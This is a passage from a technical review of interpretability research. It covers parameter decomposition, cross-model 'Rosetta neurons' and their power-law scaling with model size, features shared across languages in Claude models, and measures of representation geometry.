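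Infinitely many such sums exist, so the method searches for one in which each input needs few subcomponents. A second network learns to give every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. Training penalises high importance, and it also penalises changes in the model's output when subcomponents rated unimportant are partly or wholly removed.

A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together can miss their individual effects. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the combination of removals that does the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand it. This is much stricter than the usual test of a mask, which removes one fixed set of weights.

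One study decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents. The model was trained on the Pile, the text collection also used to train Pythia. Many of the subcomponents had an understandable role, judging by the text that activated them and by their effects on one another. In the attention layers, some of these roles were spread over several heads. An analysis that treats each head as a unit could miss such a role or mistake its parts for separate components.

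Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, separate networks that learn to imitate a layer using a large set of features. Under the standard training objectives, parameter decomposition reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts. It was also less prone to splitting one feature into several narrower ones. The researchers then edited the subcomponents involved in predicting emoticons, and the model's predictions changed as intended. This is good evidence that they correctly identified what these subcomponents do, at least for that behaviour.

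The method assumes some modularity, because Bushnaq and colleagues presume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and the training rewards a description with few active parts. Finding that each input needs few subcomponents is therefore informative only if those subcomponents also reproduce the model's output accurately. One small model can't show whether such parts become more common as models grow, but researchers could apply the same procedure to a family of models without first deciding whether to count heads, neurons or layers.

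## Counting shared neurons and features as models grow

To measure how reuse changes with model size, researchers need something they can count the same way in every model. Some have counted neurons and others features, but "shared" means different things in these counts. A neuron is shared between models if independently trained networks each develop a version of it. A feature is shared between languages or domains if one network uses it for, say, both English and Chinese text. A component is shared between tasks if one network uses it for several of them, as GPT-2 Medium does with its mover heads.

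A network reuses a component when it applies the same component to several languages, domains or tasks. Sharing between models is not reuse, because two networks may both develop a neuron that responds to JavaScript code without either using it for anything else.

### Matching neurons between models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these counts in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They counted Rosetta neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that respond to the same inputs as a neuron in another, independently trained model.

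For language models, they ran about 10 million tokens of text from the Pile through two models and recorded every neuron's activation. Two models may split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They then calculated the correlation between each neuron $u$ in one model and each neuron $v$ in the other:

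$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m^u_t-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m^v_t-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Here $m^u_t$ is the activation of neuron $u$ at position $t$, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation. Two neurons match only if each is the other's most strongly correlated neuron in the opposite model. If $u$ correlates most strongly with $v$, at 0.70, but $v$ has a correlation of 0.75 with another neuron in the first model, then $u$ and $v$ do not match.

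This rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be accidental, but two controls suggest that few are. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not rise consistently with network size. When the researchers scrambled the order of one trained model's activations, so that they were comparing responses to unrelated text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

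Dravid and colleagues compared models of similar size from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Meta's OPT. The smallest pair had roughly 100 million parameters per model and the largest about 30 billion. They also matched neurons in image-recognition models with neurons in image generators, at sizes from 80 million to 5 billion parameters. In both cases, the number of Rosetta neurons $R$ approximately followed a power law:

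$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7,$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. If 4,000 of a model's 40,000 neurons had a match, an exponent of 0.6 would predict about 16,000 matches in a model with 400,000 neurons. The share would fall from 10% to 4%.

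The law uses the number of neurons, which grows more slowly than the number of parameters. From the smallest language models to the largest, parameters increased about 300-fold, from 100 million to 30 billion, but neurons increased only about 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million. Assuming a constant relationship between the two, one can estimate what happens when either grows tenfold:

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Number of Rosetta neurons | Share of all neurons |
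|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of the earlier share |
| Neurons | 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% of the earlier share |
| Parameters | 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 45% of the earlier share |
| Parameters | 0.7 | 3.0 times as many | 62% of the earlier share |

The trend held when the researchers counted only neurons that recurred in three model families, and when they relaxed the matching rule. The curves fit closely, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each is fitted to only three to six points. Those points are enough to show a steady increase, slower than the growth in the number of neurons, but too few to distinguish a power law from other smooth curves.

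The DINOv3 family of vision models did not follow the law, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. The number of Rosetta neurons in DINOv3 rose and fell irregularly with model size. DINOv3's training constrains its internal representations to match statistics from earlier in training, which may change how it distributes features across neurons. The law therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model as well as on its size.

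Large models could have as much in common as small ones even if the share of Rosetta neurons falls. One model may use ten neurons for a function that another carries out with one, and this method would miss the similarity. Dravid and colleagues compared only activations and did not test the effect of removing these neurons, so the counts don't show how much the models depend on them.

### A possible reason for the power law

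Dravid and colleagues explain the law using superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Most features then have to share neurons. A neuron that responds mainly to one feature is likely to have a similar neuron in another network, but one that mixes many features probably won't, because the other network is likely to mix them differently.

In their model, the isolation $s_r$ of feature $r$ is a ratio measured in the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. It is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. At an isolation of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. If two networks both isolate a feature to degree $s$ and everything else in their neurons is unrelated, the correlation between those neurons is

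$$\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

An isolation of 3 therefore gives a correlation of 0.75, and an isolation of 1/3 gives only 0.25.

Some features are more useful than others. The model assumes that the importance of the $r$-th most useful feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The network has a limited budget of isolation, proportional to its number of neurons $N$, and divides it in the best way:

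$$\text{maximise } \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than perfecting a clean one. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.10. At the best division, an extra unit of isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, which gives

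$$1+s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}$$

for features up to some rank $r_0$, and zero isolation for the rest. As the network grows, $r_0$ rises roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of features isolated well enough to match. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

For example, with $\beta = 2$ and a budget of 145, the top feature gets an isolation of 99, the second 24, the fifth 3 and the tenth none. With ten times the budget, the top feature gets about 917 and the fifth about 36. If a match requires an isolation of at least 3, the number of matches rises from 5 to 15. So a network with ten times as many neurons has only three times as many matches, but the five features that matched originally are much better isolated.

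In this account, a network must reach a certain size before a given feature gets a neuron that responds only to it. That size differs between features, and the total number of matches rises smoothly as networks grow. This resembles Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills, except that a network below a feature's threshold may still represent the feature in neurons that also respond to other things. The absence of a Rosetta neuron is therefore not good evidence that a component has failed to form.

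The power law is a weak test of this explanation because nobody measured $\beta$ separately, and any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit some value of $\beta$. The researchers also recovered the predicted exponents in a simulation, but they built the model's division of isolation into the simulated neurons. The simulation therefore confirms that their matching method would detect such a pattern, but not that training produces one. A better test is the model's other prediction, that Rosetta neurons should become more selective as networks grow.

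### Selective and specialised neurons

In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing a neuron's output weights with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron aligns strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. On average, Rosetta neurons became more selective as the models grew in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the selectivity of other neurons stayed close to zero.

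For vision models, the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons for which it said yes rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. To test these judgments, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

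Part of the rise in the matched neurons' average selectivity could come from selection. If matching tends to pick out a model's most selective neurons, a fall in the matched share from 10% to 4% will raise the matched group's average even if selectivity across all neurons stays the same. But that fall would also move some selective neurons into the unmatched group, which should raise its average slightly. In Pythia and in the vision models, the unmatched group's average fell, so selection alone doesn't explain the results.

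Rosetta neurons also became more specialised as the models grew. For each Rosetta neuron in the Pythia models, the researchers found the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them by type of text. Code makes up about 12% of the text they used, so a 24% share of the top passages would mean code was over-represented by a factor of two. In larger models, code and mathematics were more over-represented, while general prose and conversation made up a smaller share of the top passages. All Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Randomly chosen neurons without a match showed no such shift.

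One matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B shows how specialised such neurons can be. The researchers used its activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. They measured the result with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. The neuron scored 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, chosen because it also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This is only one pair of neurons, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

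These results suggest that sharing between models and sharing between domains can change in opposite directions, because the neurons that recur across models increasingly serve narrow domains. This is consistent with the argument, based on Huang and colleagues' theory, that widely useful components form in fairly small networks and larger networks mostly add specialised ones. A specialised neuron may still serve many tasks within its domain, such as completing a JavaScript function and finding an error in it, but the experiments didn't test that.

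### Features shared between languages

If a function is spread over several neurons, researchers can look for it as a direction in the activations instead. Sparse dictionary learning does this by training a second network to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ are called features, $f_i$ measures how active each one is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises having many features active at once, so each input should activate only a few. Anthropic used this approach to extract millions of features from the middle layer of its Claude 3.0 Sonnet model.

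In 2025, Anthropic compared how much each of two models shares features between languages. The researchers gave each model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active. To measure overlap, they divided the number of features active in two versions of a paragraph by the number active in either, as Li and Subramani did for circuits. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

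The first and last layers had mostly language-specific features, while the middle layers had many more features shared between languages. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

Interventions suggest that shared features do the same job in each language, which shared activity alone doesn't show. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in all three languages, while suppressing the features for opposites and activating synonym features found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time. However, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at about six times their normal strength, so these features may be only part of the mechanism. The overlap was also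 incomplete. Of 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in the simplified circuit for every language.

This is better evidence of reuse inside one network than the count of Rosetta neurons, but much weaker evidence about the effect of model size. Two models can't show whether sharing rises gradually or appears at a critical size. The models may also have had different training data, and more Chinese text could increase sharing without more parameters. The result may also depend on the dictionary. If a larger dictionary splits one feature for "large" into separate English and Chinese versions, the measured overlap falls even though the model hasn't changed.

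Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses features across domains. One of its features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, whether in plain arithmetic, tables of costs, astronomical measurements or academic references. In one reference, the volume number was 36 and the journal's first volume had appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore carries out the same step in very different texts, as a subroutine would. This example covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether such features become more common as models grow.

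### Averages over all neurons

Larger models aren't necessarily easier to interpret overall. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine vision models, neither more parameters nor more training data made the units easier to understand. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

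This is compatible with Rosetta neurons becoming clearer, because they are a shrinking minority. Suppose 10% of a small model's neurons have a match, and 60% of the matched neurons and 20% of the rest can each be explained by a single feature. Overall, a single feature would explain 24% of neurons. In a larger model, the matched share might be 4%, and the explainable shares might be 80% of matched neurons and 18% of the rest. The overall figure would then fall to about 20%, so people who test neurons chosen without regard to matching would see no improvement.

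### The geometry of representations

Another approach measures how a model arranges its representations as a whole. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu tested whether distances between representations in a layer line up with the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to predict the next token. Xu compared these directions with random sets of the same size in seven Pythia models and three others.

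All the models showed some alignment. Those with at most 1,024 entries in the residual stream gradually lost it in their late layers during training, even as their loss improved. Models with at least 2,048 entries kept it. For Pythia, the boundary is between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Removing a few dominant directions restored the alignment in the small models, so a measure can miss structure that is present in a small model but hidden.

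The claim about size is now less certain. A later version of the paper, Xu (2026), *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, addresses a different question and no longer includes the claim in its conclusions. Its main finding is that the directions the unembedding matrix amplifies least have an unexpectedly large effect on predictions in all ten models tested, which range from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

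Other studies also give reason for caution about such measures. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models under controlled conditions and examined the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses substantially. Low effective rank accompanied the late decline in some small models' performance but did not cause it. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely distances between a model's representations resemble distances on a branching tree. Parameter count alone only weakly predicted this property, which depended more on the combination of model family, type of text and layer.
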